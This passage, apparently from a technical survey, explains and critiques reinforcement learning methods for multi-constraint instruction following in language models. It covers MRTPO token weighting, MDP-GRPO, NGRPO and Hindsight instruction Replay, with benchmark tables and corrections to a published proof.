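If the distances in the five-token example were 0.1 for the first four tokens and 0.9 for "hardy", the weights would be 0.69 and 2.23. The weights average 1, so they redistribute credit among the tokens without changing the total. For any one constraint, every token's credit has the same sign, whereas *Rubrics to Tokens* gave the other four tokens −0.5 for a constraint the answer had met.

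That may make MRTPO less sensitive to mistakes about which tokens matter. In an experiment on writing database queries, Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights within each answer, and average accuracy fell from 73.2 to 71.0. Accuracy without token weights was 71.6, so shuffling erased the gain, but it didn't cause a collapse like the one that random scores caused in *Rubrics to Tokens*.

The distance is often concentrated on the tokens where one would expect it. In Qwen3-4B's answers, a required closing phrase made up 4% of the tokens but accounted for 41% of the distance for that constraint. When an answer lacked its required quotation marks, the distance was concentrated on the opening token, where the first mark should have been. The annotation rules in *Rubrics to Tokens* would mark no tokens as relevant in that case.

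On IFBench, MRTPO scored 38.8 with Qwen3-4B and 38.9 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.4 and 35.7 for the same method without token weights. Both gains are more than twice their standard error over five runs. On IFEval, the difference was 0.1 points for each model, and on MulDimIF one model gained 2.5 points while the other lost 1.8. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer. Zhai and colleagues also ran CoRT, which another team developed, and found no improvement over GRPO, but they may not have used the best settings for it.

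Large changes in prediction don't always mark important tokens. *CriPO* (2026) also uses the policy's own predictions to adjust token-level credit. In answers to medical questions, the tokens it selected included facts and numbers, but also function words that carry little meaning alone. In mathematics, *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* found that revealing the outcome to a model often shifts its predictions most on interchangeable wording. Its method gives the most sensitive tokens less credit, the opposite of MRTPO's rule, and improved on GRPO. This result may be compatible with MRTPO's, because the exact wording matters little in most mathematical solutions but many constraints are about wording.

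### When no sample meets a constraint

With token-level credit, a model can learn from answers that each meet only some of the constraints. If one answer includes "hardy" and another avoids "very", updates can encourage both choices, making later answers more likely to combine them. This can raise the rate of full success even if no answer in the group met every constraint, as long as at least one answer met each constraint.

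Forbidden words are a partial exception. If all eight answers contain "very", *Rubrics to Tokens* can still make that word less likely, though this doesn't teach the model what to write instead.

Neither *Rubrics to Tokens* nor MRTPO can reinforce a required phrase that the policy hasn't written. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, a missing phrase has no relevant tokens. In MRTPO, all eight answers receive the same verdict, so the advantage for that constraint is zero and the method skips the comparison.

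## Learning when all samples score the same: MDP-GRPO

GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of answers in a group, so it gets no learning signal when every answer earns the same reward. MDP-GRPO, which Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues published in June 2026, also compares each answer with a fixed standard, so a group of equally poor answers still produces an update. MDP stands for multi-temperature sampling, dual-anchor advantages and prospect-theoretic shaping. The method trains on the partial-credit reward and uses only constraints that programs can check.

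### Three faults in group normalisation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues find three faults in this.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, as it did with nearly tied preference scores. Suppose seven of eight answers meet five of six constraints and the other meets four. GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the other −2.65. It would give the same advantages if the seven met all six constraints and the other met none, although the gap in reward would be six times as large.

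Subtracting the mean removes information about the absolute level of success. If two answers meet one of four constraints and the other two meet none, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages are the same if two answers meet all four constraints and the other two meet three.

Equal rewards give no training signal. Eight answers all get zero whether each meets one of the four constraints or three.

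Leaving out the division is a simpler way to avoid magnifying the differences. The Dr. GRPO variant does this, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that it then optimises the plain success rate. In the six-constraint example, the weakest answer would get −0.15 in one case and −0.88 in the other. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues don't test this alternative.

Losing the absolute level may not be a fault, because a baseline is meant to remove it. The difficulty of a prompt doesn't indicate which of the policy's answers is better.

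### A different temperature for each sample

The sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. If one token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to 98%.

MDP-GRPO samples each answer in a group at its own temperature, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in a group of four. Mixing low-temperature answers with ordinary ones makes different rewards more likely. But no temperature in this example is above 1, so the mixture won't produce more of the answers that are improbable under the policy. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) had already proposed using several temperatures per prompt, and the version tested in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) used temperatures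 from 1.0 to 1.4.

### An advantage measured against a fixed standard

The fixed standard is an imaginary model that meets each constraint half the time, as if by tossing a coin. With $C$ constraints, its average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $1/(2\sqrt{C})$. The second advantage is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's reward $r$ differs from that average:

$$\delta=2\sqrt{C}\,(r-0.5)$$

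With four constraints, an answer that meets none gets −2, one that meets two gets 0, and one that meets all four gets +2.

MDP-GRPO then reshapes both this advantage and the ordinary GRPO advantage $z$. If $v$ stands for either one, the shaped value is

$$\tilde v=\begin{cases}1.25\tanh(0.8v) & \text{if } v\ge 0\\ 2\tanh(0.8v) & \text{if } v<0\end{cases}$$

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1, so the shaped value always lies between −2 and +1.25. A failure therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a success of the same size. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. This is only an analogy, but there is some evidence for the choice. When Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues reversed the weights to favour successes, they saw no consistent gain.

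The final advantage is a weighted sum:

$$A=0.8\,\tilde z+0.2\,\tilde\delta$$

The table applies it to the groups described above. In each cell, the first number is for the better answers and the second is for the worse ones.

| Group | GRPO | MDP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Seven meet 5 of 6 constraints, one meets 4 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.51, −1.41 |
| Seven meet 6 of 6, one meets none | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.53, −1.94 |
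| Two meet 1 of 4, two meet none | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.40, −1.43 |
| Two meet 4 of 4, two meet 3 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.89, −0.90 |

MDP-GRPO distinguishes the groups that GRPO treated alike, but it only partly corrects the magnification. Making the reward gap six times as large increases the penalty for the worst answer by less than 40%.

For tied groups, $z$ is zero and only the fixed standard matters. These are the updates for eight answers that all meet the same number of four constraints:

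| Constraints each answer meets | $\delta$ | Shaped value | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1.84 | −0.37 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.83 | +0.17 |
| 4 | +2 | +1.15 | +0.23 |

A group that meets exactly half its constraints still gives no signal.

### Rewarding answers that all fail

Eight answers that each meet three of four constraints get +0.17, although all of them fail the strict test. This could help a policy that often meets only one or two constraints, because it makes the better answers more common.

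It is less useful for a policy that has settled at three of the four constraints. When every answer gets the same advantage, the average update is zero, but only if the trainer samples from exactly the distribution it updates. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that if sampling favours likely tokens, a constant positive advantage tends to make the policy more predictable, and a constant negative one tends to make it more varied. MDP-GRPO favours likely tokens by sampling at temperatures below 1 and excluding the least likely tokens. Unless its code corrects for this, rewarding the tied group would make the policy's answers less varied, even though meeting the fourth constraint requires a new one. Penalising a group stuck at one of four should make the answers more varied, which is more helpful. Wang and colleagues tested their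 theory on mathematics, so these effects are only a prediction for MDP-GRPO.

The shaping also gives the least credit for the last constraint. Meeting a fourth constraint raises the shaped value by 0.32, while meeting a second raises it by 1.33. Once a success appears, however, the comparison within the group has the larger effect. If one answer meets all four constraints and seven meet three, the success gets +1.20 and the others get −0.30.

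Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tried two other standards that avoid rewarding near misses. The first is 0.5 or the group's average reward, whichever is higher. Eight answers that all score three out of four are then neither rewarded nor penalised, while eight that all score one out of four are still penalised. This version matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's training reward without extra drift, so rewarding near misses seems unnecessary. The second standard is halfway between the group's average and full marks, which penalises every tied group that falls short of full marks. The policy trained with this standard drifted far from its starting point and earned much less reward than under GRPO.

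### Uneven results on two small models

The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each, sampling eight responses per prompt. The table gives strict success, the percentage of prompts on which a model met every constraint. The "hard test" is their own set of 500 prompts.

| Training | Gemma, hard test | Llama, hard test | Gemma, IFEval | Llama, IFEval | Gemma, FollowBench | Llama, FollowBench |
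|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 20.8 | 45.1 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 59.8 |
| GRPO | 29.0 | 24.8 | 62.4 | 58.5 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| Mixed temperatures only | 29.6 | 24.6 | 63.7 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| Fixed standard only | 32.6 | 24.9 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Shaping only | 30.6 | 23.6 | 65.8 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Fixed standard and shaping | 33.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
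| Full MDP-GRPO | 32.8 | 25.2 | 64.1 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 59.1 |

On the hard test, most of Gemma's improvement comes from ordinary GRPO. The full method adds another 3.8 points for Gemma but only 0.4 points, or two prompts, for Llama. The method scores higher without the mixed temperatures in all six columns. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 5.0% in strict success for Llama, but in its tables the full method beats GRPO by at most 2.0 points on that model.

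The gains are larger on long lists of constraints. With five constraints, the version with the fixed standard and shaping met them all about 20% of the time, compared with about 12% for GRPO. Tied failures should be most common on long lists, so this pattern fits the explanation that the fixed standard helps by restoring a signal. But the test has only 500 prompts across six difficulty levels, so an 8-point gap at one level may represent few prompts.

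The results with groups of four fit that explanation less well. Smaller groups tie more often, so the fixed standard should help more. But using it alone left Gemma's strict success on the hard test almost unchanged (28.5%, compared with 28.6% for GRPO) and raised Llama's by 1.0 point. With groups of eight, it had raised Gemma's by 3.6 points.

Mixed temperatures did better in small groups. Used alone with groups of four, they raised strict success on the hard test from 28.6% to 30.6% for Gemma and from 21.6% to 22.8% for Llama. The full method beat the version without mixed temperatures in all six comparisons, the reverse of the result with groups of eight. Gemma's 30.6% was also higher than the 29.0% from GRPO with groups of eight, which uses twice as many samples, but its IFEval score was 3 points lower.

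The researchers don't report repeated runs, so some of these differences may be chance. They also tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters. A larger model may meet more constraints from the start and so produce fewer tied failures for the method to learn from.

### An imaginary perfect answer

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed another way to learn from groups in which every answer fails. It adds an imaginary answer with full marks when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. This answer has no text for the policy to train on.

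If all $G$ real answers earn the same reward $c$, which is below the maximum of 1, each gets

$$A=\frac{c-\frac{Gc+1}{G+1}}{\frac{\sqrt G}{G+1}(1-c)}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt G}$$

For a group of eight, this is −0.35. Since $c$ cancels out, NGRPO would penalise eight answers that meet three of four constraints as much as eight that meet none. MDP-GRPO would reward the answers that meet three. NGRPO's rule agrees with the strict test but ignores partial progress.

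The imaginary answer affects mixed groups too. A lone success among eight answers gets +1.87 instead of +2.65, and each failure gets −0.53 instead of −0.38. These stronger penalties could destabilise training, so in each round of updates NGRPO limits decreases in a token's probability more tightly than increases.

Nan and colleagues tested NGRPO on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. On the AIME 2025 competition, average accuracy rose from 10.0% with GRPO to 10.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 53% to 60%, or two more problems out of 30. On a score that summarises success from one attempt to 256, GRPO reached 28.3 on AIME, NGRPO without the all-failed groups reached 30.5, and the complete method reached 31.3. So about three-quarters of the gain on AIME, and about two-thirds on another competition test, came from changes to how the model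 learned from groups that already contained a success.

### What penalties can teach without a success

Penalising failures can work well when a model can already produce some correct answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on its wrong answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as high as the 76.3% from GRPO. Before training, the model could already solve 96.9% of these problems at least once in 256 attempts, and that figure didn't change, so the penalties made existing solutions more common. Performance declined after hundreds of updates based on failures alone.

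In the simplified policy described earlier, penalizing a failed response shifts its lost probability mostly to common alternatives. Suppose the policy writes four bullets 90% of the time, five bullets 9% and the required three 1%. A small penalty for writing four sends about 94% of the lost probability to five and 6% to three. Later penalties for writing five can then move the policy towards three. This process of elimination can work when there are only a few options, but a required closing sentence has too many wrong alternatives.

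He, Sun and colleagues (2026) separately tested penalties for all-failed groups in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Their method adds several imaginary rewards to a tied group. Applying it only to all-failed groups raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 58.6% to 63.2%, averaged over five runs. This is better evidence than NGRPO's that such groups can be useful, but the model initially solved the training problems 30% to 50% of the time. As shown earlier, the average effect of such penalties shrinks as the success rate falls, and is zero for a model that never succeeds.

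Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied that extreme case. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through star-shaped networks with ten arms, which it never managed before training. It still solved none after ordinary reinforcement learning or any of three methods designed for scarce rewards. One of the three penalises failures more heavily when successes are rarer. Even on an easier puzzle that the model could learn through ordinary training, those penalties made it repeat the same characters over and over.

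## Relabelling failed answers as successes: Hindsight instruction Replay

An answer that fails a long instruction usually meets some of its constraints, so it would have fully succeeded if the user had asked for only those. Hindsight relabelling changes the instruction to match what the answer achieved, then trains the policy on the new pair as a success. In December 2025 Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to lists of constraints in Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), and ICML accepted their paper for 2026. Unlike a penalty, HiR gives the policy something to imitate even when every answer in a group has failed.

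### From missed goals to unmet constraints

The idea comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot earns no reward, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm therefore stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the place it reached as the goal.

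They first tried relabelling on a puzzle in which the program flips bits one at a time and earns a reward only when the whole string matches a target. An ordinary learning algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it.

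Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a reward based on the object's distance from its target, which resembles partial credit. With that reward, the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest this was partly because the reward penalizes clumsy pushes, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. Partial credit has worked much better for constraints.

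Relabelling needs an easy way to find a goal that an outcome satisfies. When the task is to move a box on a table, that goal is the box's final position. When the task is to answer a prompt with constraints, the checkers have already recorded which constraints the answer meets, so deleting the unmet ones from the prompt leaves an instruction that the answer satisfies.

An instruction without such a list is harder to relabel. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained robots to follow instructions in ordinary language. They needed a second model to watch a video of each failed attempt and write an instruction that described it. Training went worse when this model couldn't reply that the robot had done nothing worth describing.

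Hindsight was used with language models before HiR. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relabelled a prompt according to whether the model's answer was correct, then trained the model to produce that answer from the new prompt. This method beat PPO by 11.2% on 12 reasoning tasks. The HiR paper describes hindsight replay as unexplored in reinforcement learning for language models, which is true only in the narrow sense that the 2023 method used supervised training on answers sampled from the model.

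### One failed answer, two training pairs

Suppose the user who wants a houseplant adds a fifth constraint, that the answer must end with "Happy growing!" The snake-plant answer lacks this phrase and has one bullet too many, so it meets three of the five constraints.

HiR keeps the original instruction and answer as a pair with a reward of 0. It also creates a second pair from the same answer and a copy of the instruction without the bullet count and the closing phrase.

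| Instruction | Constraints | Constraints met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Relabelled | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Partial credit would give this answer 0.6 for the original instruction. If the other answers in the group are worse, that reward can reinforce writing four bullets when the user asks for three. HiR reinforces the answer only for an instruction that doesn't mention bullets.

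For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The policy writes six answers, and the checkers judge every constraint.
2. Each answer gets the strict reward for the original instruction.
3. HiR scores the failed answers and selects two to replay.
4. It deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction separately for each selected answer, and gives both new pairs a reward of 1.
5. The policy trains on the six original pairs and the two relabelled ones.

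### Choosing which failures to replay

The selection score adds the policy's entropy while writing the answer (its uncertainty about each next token) to a term that depends on how many constraints the answer meets. The constraint term's weight starts at 2 and grows during training, so HiR favours varied answers at first and near misses later.

The published formula sums the entropy over all the answer's tokens, which puts the two quantities on very different scales. If the average entropy is 0.3 per token, a 200-token answer scores 60 and a 300-token answer scores 90. At the starting weight, meeting one more constraint adds at most 2. Early in training, the selection would therefore depend almost entirely on length and favour long answers, including those that break a word limit.

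The experiments suggest that the code divides the entropy by the answer's length. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting weight and got the best results near 2 with all their models, while very small and very large weights did noticeably worse. The starting weight could hardly have mattered so much if the entropy had been a sum of 60 or 90. If the entropy is averaged, a gap of 0.2 between two answers would be similar in size to the constraint term. They also report that answers didn't grow longer during training.

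### Learning a preference between instructions

Zhang and colleagues describe HiR as learning two kinds of preference. The usual kind compares good and bad answers to the same instruction. The second compares different instructions for the same answer. For example, the snake-plant answer counts as a success for the short instruction and a failure for the long one.

The update itself supports this description. Let $x$ be the original instruction, $x'$ the relabelled one and $y$ the replayed answer. Leaving aside the limits on how far the policy can move, the answer contributes

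$$a\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x')-b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive if the relabelled pair scores above the baseline and the original pair below it. The first term makes the answer more likely for the short instruction, and the second makes it less likely for the long one.

To see why both terms matter, suppose a simplified policy has two adjustable numbers for each answer. The first, $u$, sets how likely the answer is in general. The second, $v$, applies only if the prompt contains the two deleted constraints. It starts at 0, so the policy ignores those constraints at first.

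| Training pair | Effect on $u$ | Effect on $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, reward 0 | Falls | Falls |
| Relabelled instruction, reward 1 | Rises | None |
| Both, if $a=b$ | None | Falls |

Training on the failure alone makes the answer less likely for both instructions, even though it is a good answer to the shorter instruction. Training on both pairs teaches the policy to avoid the answer only when the prompt contains the constraints the answer breaks. The lost probability still goes mostly to other common answers, so the policy doesn't learn how to write three bullets.

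The original pair gets a negative advantage even in a group where every answer failed, because HiR takes its baseline from the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does. Under GRPO, the original pairs in such a group would have zero advantage, and the contrast would disappear.

Some other methods compare instructions more directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) include a loss that raises an answer's probability under its own instruction relative to its probability under the other instructions in the batch. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs by software agents and builds DPO pairs in which the same run is preferred with its new goal and rejected with its old one. In both methods, the training signal weakens once the model clearly separates the instructions, whereas HiR's update has no such built-in stopping point.

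### Errors in the published proof

Zhang and colleagues also give a formal proof that their objective is a form of preference learning, but it doesn't work as printed. It relies on importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi$ is the policy being updated, then

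$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,A\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A]$$

The ratio disappears on the right because the answers now come from $\pi$. The printed proof changes the average to $\pi$ but leaves a factor of $\pi$ for each token inside it, so the policy's probability counts twice. Maximising that expression would weight each success by the policy's probability of writing it. A success that the policy writes 0.1% of the time would carry a hundredth of the weight of one it writes 10% of the time, which is the opposite of what is needed to learn from rare successes.

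The relabelled pairs raise a second difficulty. Their ratio compares probabilities under two different instructions:

$$\rho'_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x',y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Importance sampling with this ratio should turn an average over answers to the long instruction into one over answers to the short instruction, but the proof still treats the answers as answers to the long one. A corrected proof would still need a further argument, because HiR chooses $x'$ after seeing the answer.

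The proof also contains an arithmetic slip. The objective gives each of the six original pairs a weight of 1/6, but when the proof separates the two replayed answers from the other four, it changes their weights to 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. This triples the penalty on the replayed answers and makes the two halves of the instruction preference look evenly balanced. In the objective, though, a relabelled pair has three times the weight of its original pair, before accounting for the advantages.

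These errors don't affect the training, which uses the original objective rather than the formula derived from it. The direct calculation above is also unaffected, so the general description holds without the proof.

### Correcting for the changed instruction

The policy wrote each replayed answer in response to the long instruction, and an exact method would correct for this over the whole answer. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017) derived that correction in *Hindsight policy gradients*. It multiplies the probability ratios for all the steps that led to a reward, which means every token when the answer is scored at the end.

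Such products quickly become too small or too large to be useful as answers get longer. If every token in a 300-token answer were 6% less likely under the new instruction, the product would be about 0.00000001. If every token were 5% more likely, it would be above two million. Rauber and colleagues found that the exact estimator made learning unstable, probably for this reason, and used a normalised version in their experiments.

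HiR uses each token's ratio on its own instead of multiplying the ratios together, which introduces some bias but avoids extreme values. Xu and colleagues made the same compromise with robots. They found a median ratio of 0.94 for a single step, but a median product of about two trillionths. Both the exact correction and a normalised version of it performed worse than ordinary GRPO. This is reasonable evidence for HiR's choice, although a robot's movements and an answer's tokens may behave differently.

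The ratio also affects clipping, which stops an update from moving a token's probability too far. Deleting a constraint changes the model's predictions immediately, so a relabelled pair can exceed the limit before any update. For example, if the prompt bans the word "very", deleting the ban may make that word several times more likely. The standard rule would then stop raising the word's probability while still reinforcing the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that HiR clips more tokens than ordinary training, and that these tend to be connecting words that carry little information.

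### Results on three models

The training set, HIR-16K, contains 16,969 prompts from four public sources, including the data behind VerIF and IF-RLVR. The prompts include 76,456 hard constraints and 46,536 soft ones, about seven constraints per prompt in total. Zhang and colleagues compared HiR with the strict reward, partial credit and a version of HiR that replays failures at random.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | Llama 3.2 3B, IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Qwen3-4B, IFEval | Qwen3-4B, IFBench |
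|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 23.8 | 72.6 | 26.2 | 83.4 | 29.9 |
| Strict reward | 77.6 | 25.3 | 76.2 | 31.1 | 85.0 | 34.1 |
| Partial credit | 79.1 | 26.6 | 77.3 | 31.6 | 85.8 | 36.9 |
| Random replay | 79.9 | 28.2 | 79.5 | 33.7 | 85.2 | 38.8 |
| HiR | 83.6 | 30.4 | 81.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 40.5 |

The other five benchmarks were CFBench, MulDimIF, FollowBench, InfoBench and ComplexBench. HiR beat partial credit in all 21 comparisons, by 3.2 points on average. Relabelling itself, tested with random replay, accounts for about 60% of that gain and the selection rule for the rest, although the selection rule mattered more for Llama on IFEval.

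HiR also did better than training on a stronger model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers to the same prompts raised Llama's IFEval score only to 73.0 and left Qwen3-4B's unchanged. Baselines beat HiR only on FollowBench with Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO on pairs of GPT-5 and Qwen answers scored 66.7, random replay scored 66.2, and HiR scored 65.1.

The largest gains over partial credit were on MulDimIF, where Llama improved from 77.6 to 84.9. Some of the training prompts also came from MulDimIF, so the IFBench gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points are better evidence of general improvement. Zhang and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each model, which reduces noise in the testing but not the variation between training runs. Given the variation that Zhai and colleagues found on IFBench, a single 4-point gain could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain similar gains on three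 models.

The HiR paper's baselines seem to have been strong. In *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-4B model on the same prompts using GRPO with partial credit. The trained model scored 32.9 on IFBench, 4 points below the same baseline in the HiR paper, although the untrained model scored 29.9 in both. *Rubrics to Tokens* reported 32.3. Comparing HiR's 40.5 with these lower figures would exaggerate its advantage. Zheng and colleagues compared many training methods but didn't include HiR.

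Zhang and colleagues also tested whether HiR harmed other abilities. Most changes in mathematics and science scores were small, and the paper reports no significant drop. But Qwen3-4B fell from 69.6 to 67.2 on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test of knowledge and reasoning. On a test of that size, 2.4 points is about four standard errors, so the choice of questions can't easily explain the fall. Llama gained 2.8 points on the same test. The test requires a final line in a set format, so a change in how reliably the models follow that format could explain some of each result.

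The paper's efficiency claim rests on training curves in which HiR scores higher than partial credit after the same number of prompts. HiR's six sampled and two replayed answers add up to the group size of eight listed for every method, so it apparently generates a quarter fewer answers per prompt than the others. If sampling takes up as large a share of training as it did in the *Rubrics to Tokens* run, this would save about a fifth of the total. The relabelled pairs need no new sampling or judging, but they still add computation to the update.

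### Constraints that no answer meets

A relabelled instruction keeps only the constraints that the answer meets. If no answer ends with "Happy growing!", HiR deletes that constraint every time, so training never includes a positive example of it.

Relabelling helps with constraints that the policy meets rarely. Suppose a policy independently meets four constraints 60% of the time each and a fifth 2% of the time. Eight ordinary samples per prompt would produce about two responses that meet all five per 100 prompts. With six samples and two random replays per prompt, the policy would get about five positive examples of the fifth constraint per 100 prompts, most of them from replay. If the policy never met the fifth constraint, neither method would produce any positive examples of it.

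Hindsight in robotics is less limited here because it replaces the goal instead of deleting it. Similarly, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) changes the target number in the prompt to the result that the model's calculation reached. HiR doesn't make such substitutions, though many constraints would allow them. An 85-word answer that breaks a 60-word limit could become a success for a 90-word limit. The snake-plant answer's last sentence could become the required closing phrase, which would give the policy an example of an ending that matches the prompt.

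Training on related successes can also teach a policy to reach a goal it has never reached. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to close a microwave, starting from a policy that never succeeded. With ordinary GRPO, success stayed at zero. When they relabelled failed attempts with what the robot had done instead, such as pulling the door open or putting a mug inside, success reached 60% after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. Shuffling the new instructions among the attempts, with rewards unchanged, reduced success from 94% to zero, so the gain depended on matching instructions to behaviour and not simply on having more rewards. Relabelling could similarly help a language model that can write three bullets or a closing phrase but not yet both in one answer. A phrase that the model has never copied from a prompt would be harder to teach this way.

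### Easier prompts and uneven comparisons

Relabelled prompts are easier than the originals by construction. A constraint that the policy meets 90% of the time remains in about 90% of them, while one it meets 2% of the time remains in about 2%. Much of the replay therefore trains the policy on what it already does well. The growing weight on constraints met partly corrects this, because later replays keep more of the original constraints.

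Indirect evidence suggests that easier prompts alone do not explain HiR's gain of 3.2 points. Zheng and colleagues added easier prompts to distillation, which trains a small model to match a teacher model's predictions. These were versions of the training prompts with one constraint removed, with a random subset of the constraints, or with a single constraint. Average scores over seven benchmarks rose by at most 0.6 points. But distillation gives the model a signal for every token, so it needs easy successes less than reinforcement learning does. A direct test would have the policy write new answers to the shortened prompts and compare the results with HiR's.

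Replay could also distort the comparison between rewards, because a relabelled answer always gets 1, even if the policy nearly always satisfies the shortened instruction. Suppose 10% of the sampled answers in a batch succeed. Without replay, as in the earlier example, each success has an advantage of +3.0 and each failure −0.33. If HiR's replayed pairs enter the same batch average, 32.5% of the rewards are 1, and the advantages become +1.44 and −0.69. Easy relabelled successes would then cut the credit for a real success by about half and about double the penalty for every failure.

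Xu and colleagues avoided this by choosing one new instruction for the whole group. Their judge model then scored all eight attempts against it, so GRPO compared attempts at the same task. If every attempt succeeds, the rewards have zero variance and the policy learns nothing from an instruction that is too easy. They found that relabelling every group was worse than relabelling only groups with an average reward below 0.8.

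Doing the same with constraints would take little extra compute. Suppose two of the other five houseplant answers also meet the three remaining constraints and three don't. Under the short instruction, the six rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives GRPO advantages of +1 and −1. The checkers have already judged each constraint for every answer, so the new rewards need no further calls to the judge model. The policy would also train on failures for the short instruction, which HiR never provides.

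Errors by the judge are another weakness, because HiR turns each mistaken "met" into part of a positive example. If 10% of the judge's positive verdicts on soft constraints were wrong, independently of one another, a relabelled prompt with two soft constraints would have a 19% chance of containing a false one. Ding found that 5.9% of the new goals in relabelled agent runs were wrong. Discarding runs with serious errors and requiring two different judge models to agree reduced this to 2.9%. HiR uses a single judge for soft constraints. The same judge scores several of its benchmarks, but programs score IFEval and IFBench, so the gains there don't depend on the judge.

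### Changing a constraint before writing the answer

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, from August 2026, also teaches a model that the same answer can be right for one instruction and wrong for another. It changes the constraint in advance, then looks for answers that separate the two versions. The changed constraint can relate to the original in three ways, as in this example with a limit of fewer than 60 words:

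| Relationship | Changed constraint | Answers that meet both |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Fewer than 80 words | All answers under 60 words |
| Partial overlap | 40 to 80 words | Answers of 40 to 59 words |
| Disjoint | More than 80 words | None |

The method builds preference pairs from each relationship. When the original and changed length limits partially overlap, a 30-word or 50-word answer is preferred to a 70-word one under the original limit, while a 50-word or 70-word answer is preferred to a 30-word one under the changed limit. Unlike HiR, the method keeps a length requirement in both instructions, so the model gets positive examples for each.

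In the main version, DeepSeek-V3.1 writes the answers and the model trains on them with DPO. In the online version, the model being trained writes the answers itself. The table shows results for two models trained on 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested on the other 108 and on IFBench.

| Source of answers | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
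| No training | 71.2 | 26.5 | 80.6 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 88.0 | 36.4 |
| The model itself | 76.9 | 33.3 | 85.8 | 27.6 |

The stronger model's answers helped much more in two of the four columns, as expected if the trained models rarely produced correct answers themselves. The IFEval scores are inflated because the training and test prompts share the same constraint types. A single test prompt also changes the score by almost a full point.

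In an ablation with Qwen2.5-7B, every relationship contributed. Removing disjoint pairs hurt most, lowering the IFEval score from 90.7 to 82.9. Disjoint pairs give the sharpest contrast because no answer can satisfy both instructions.

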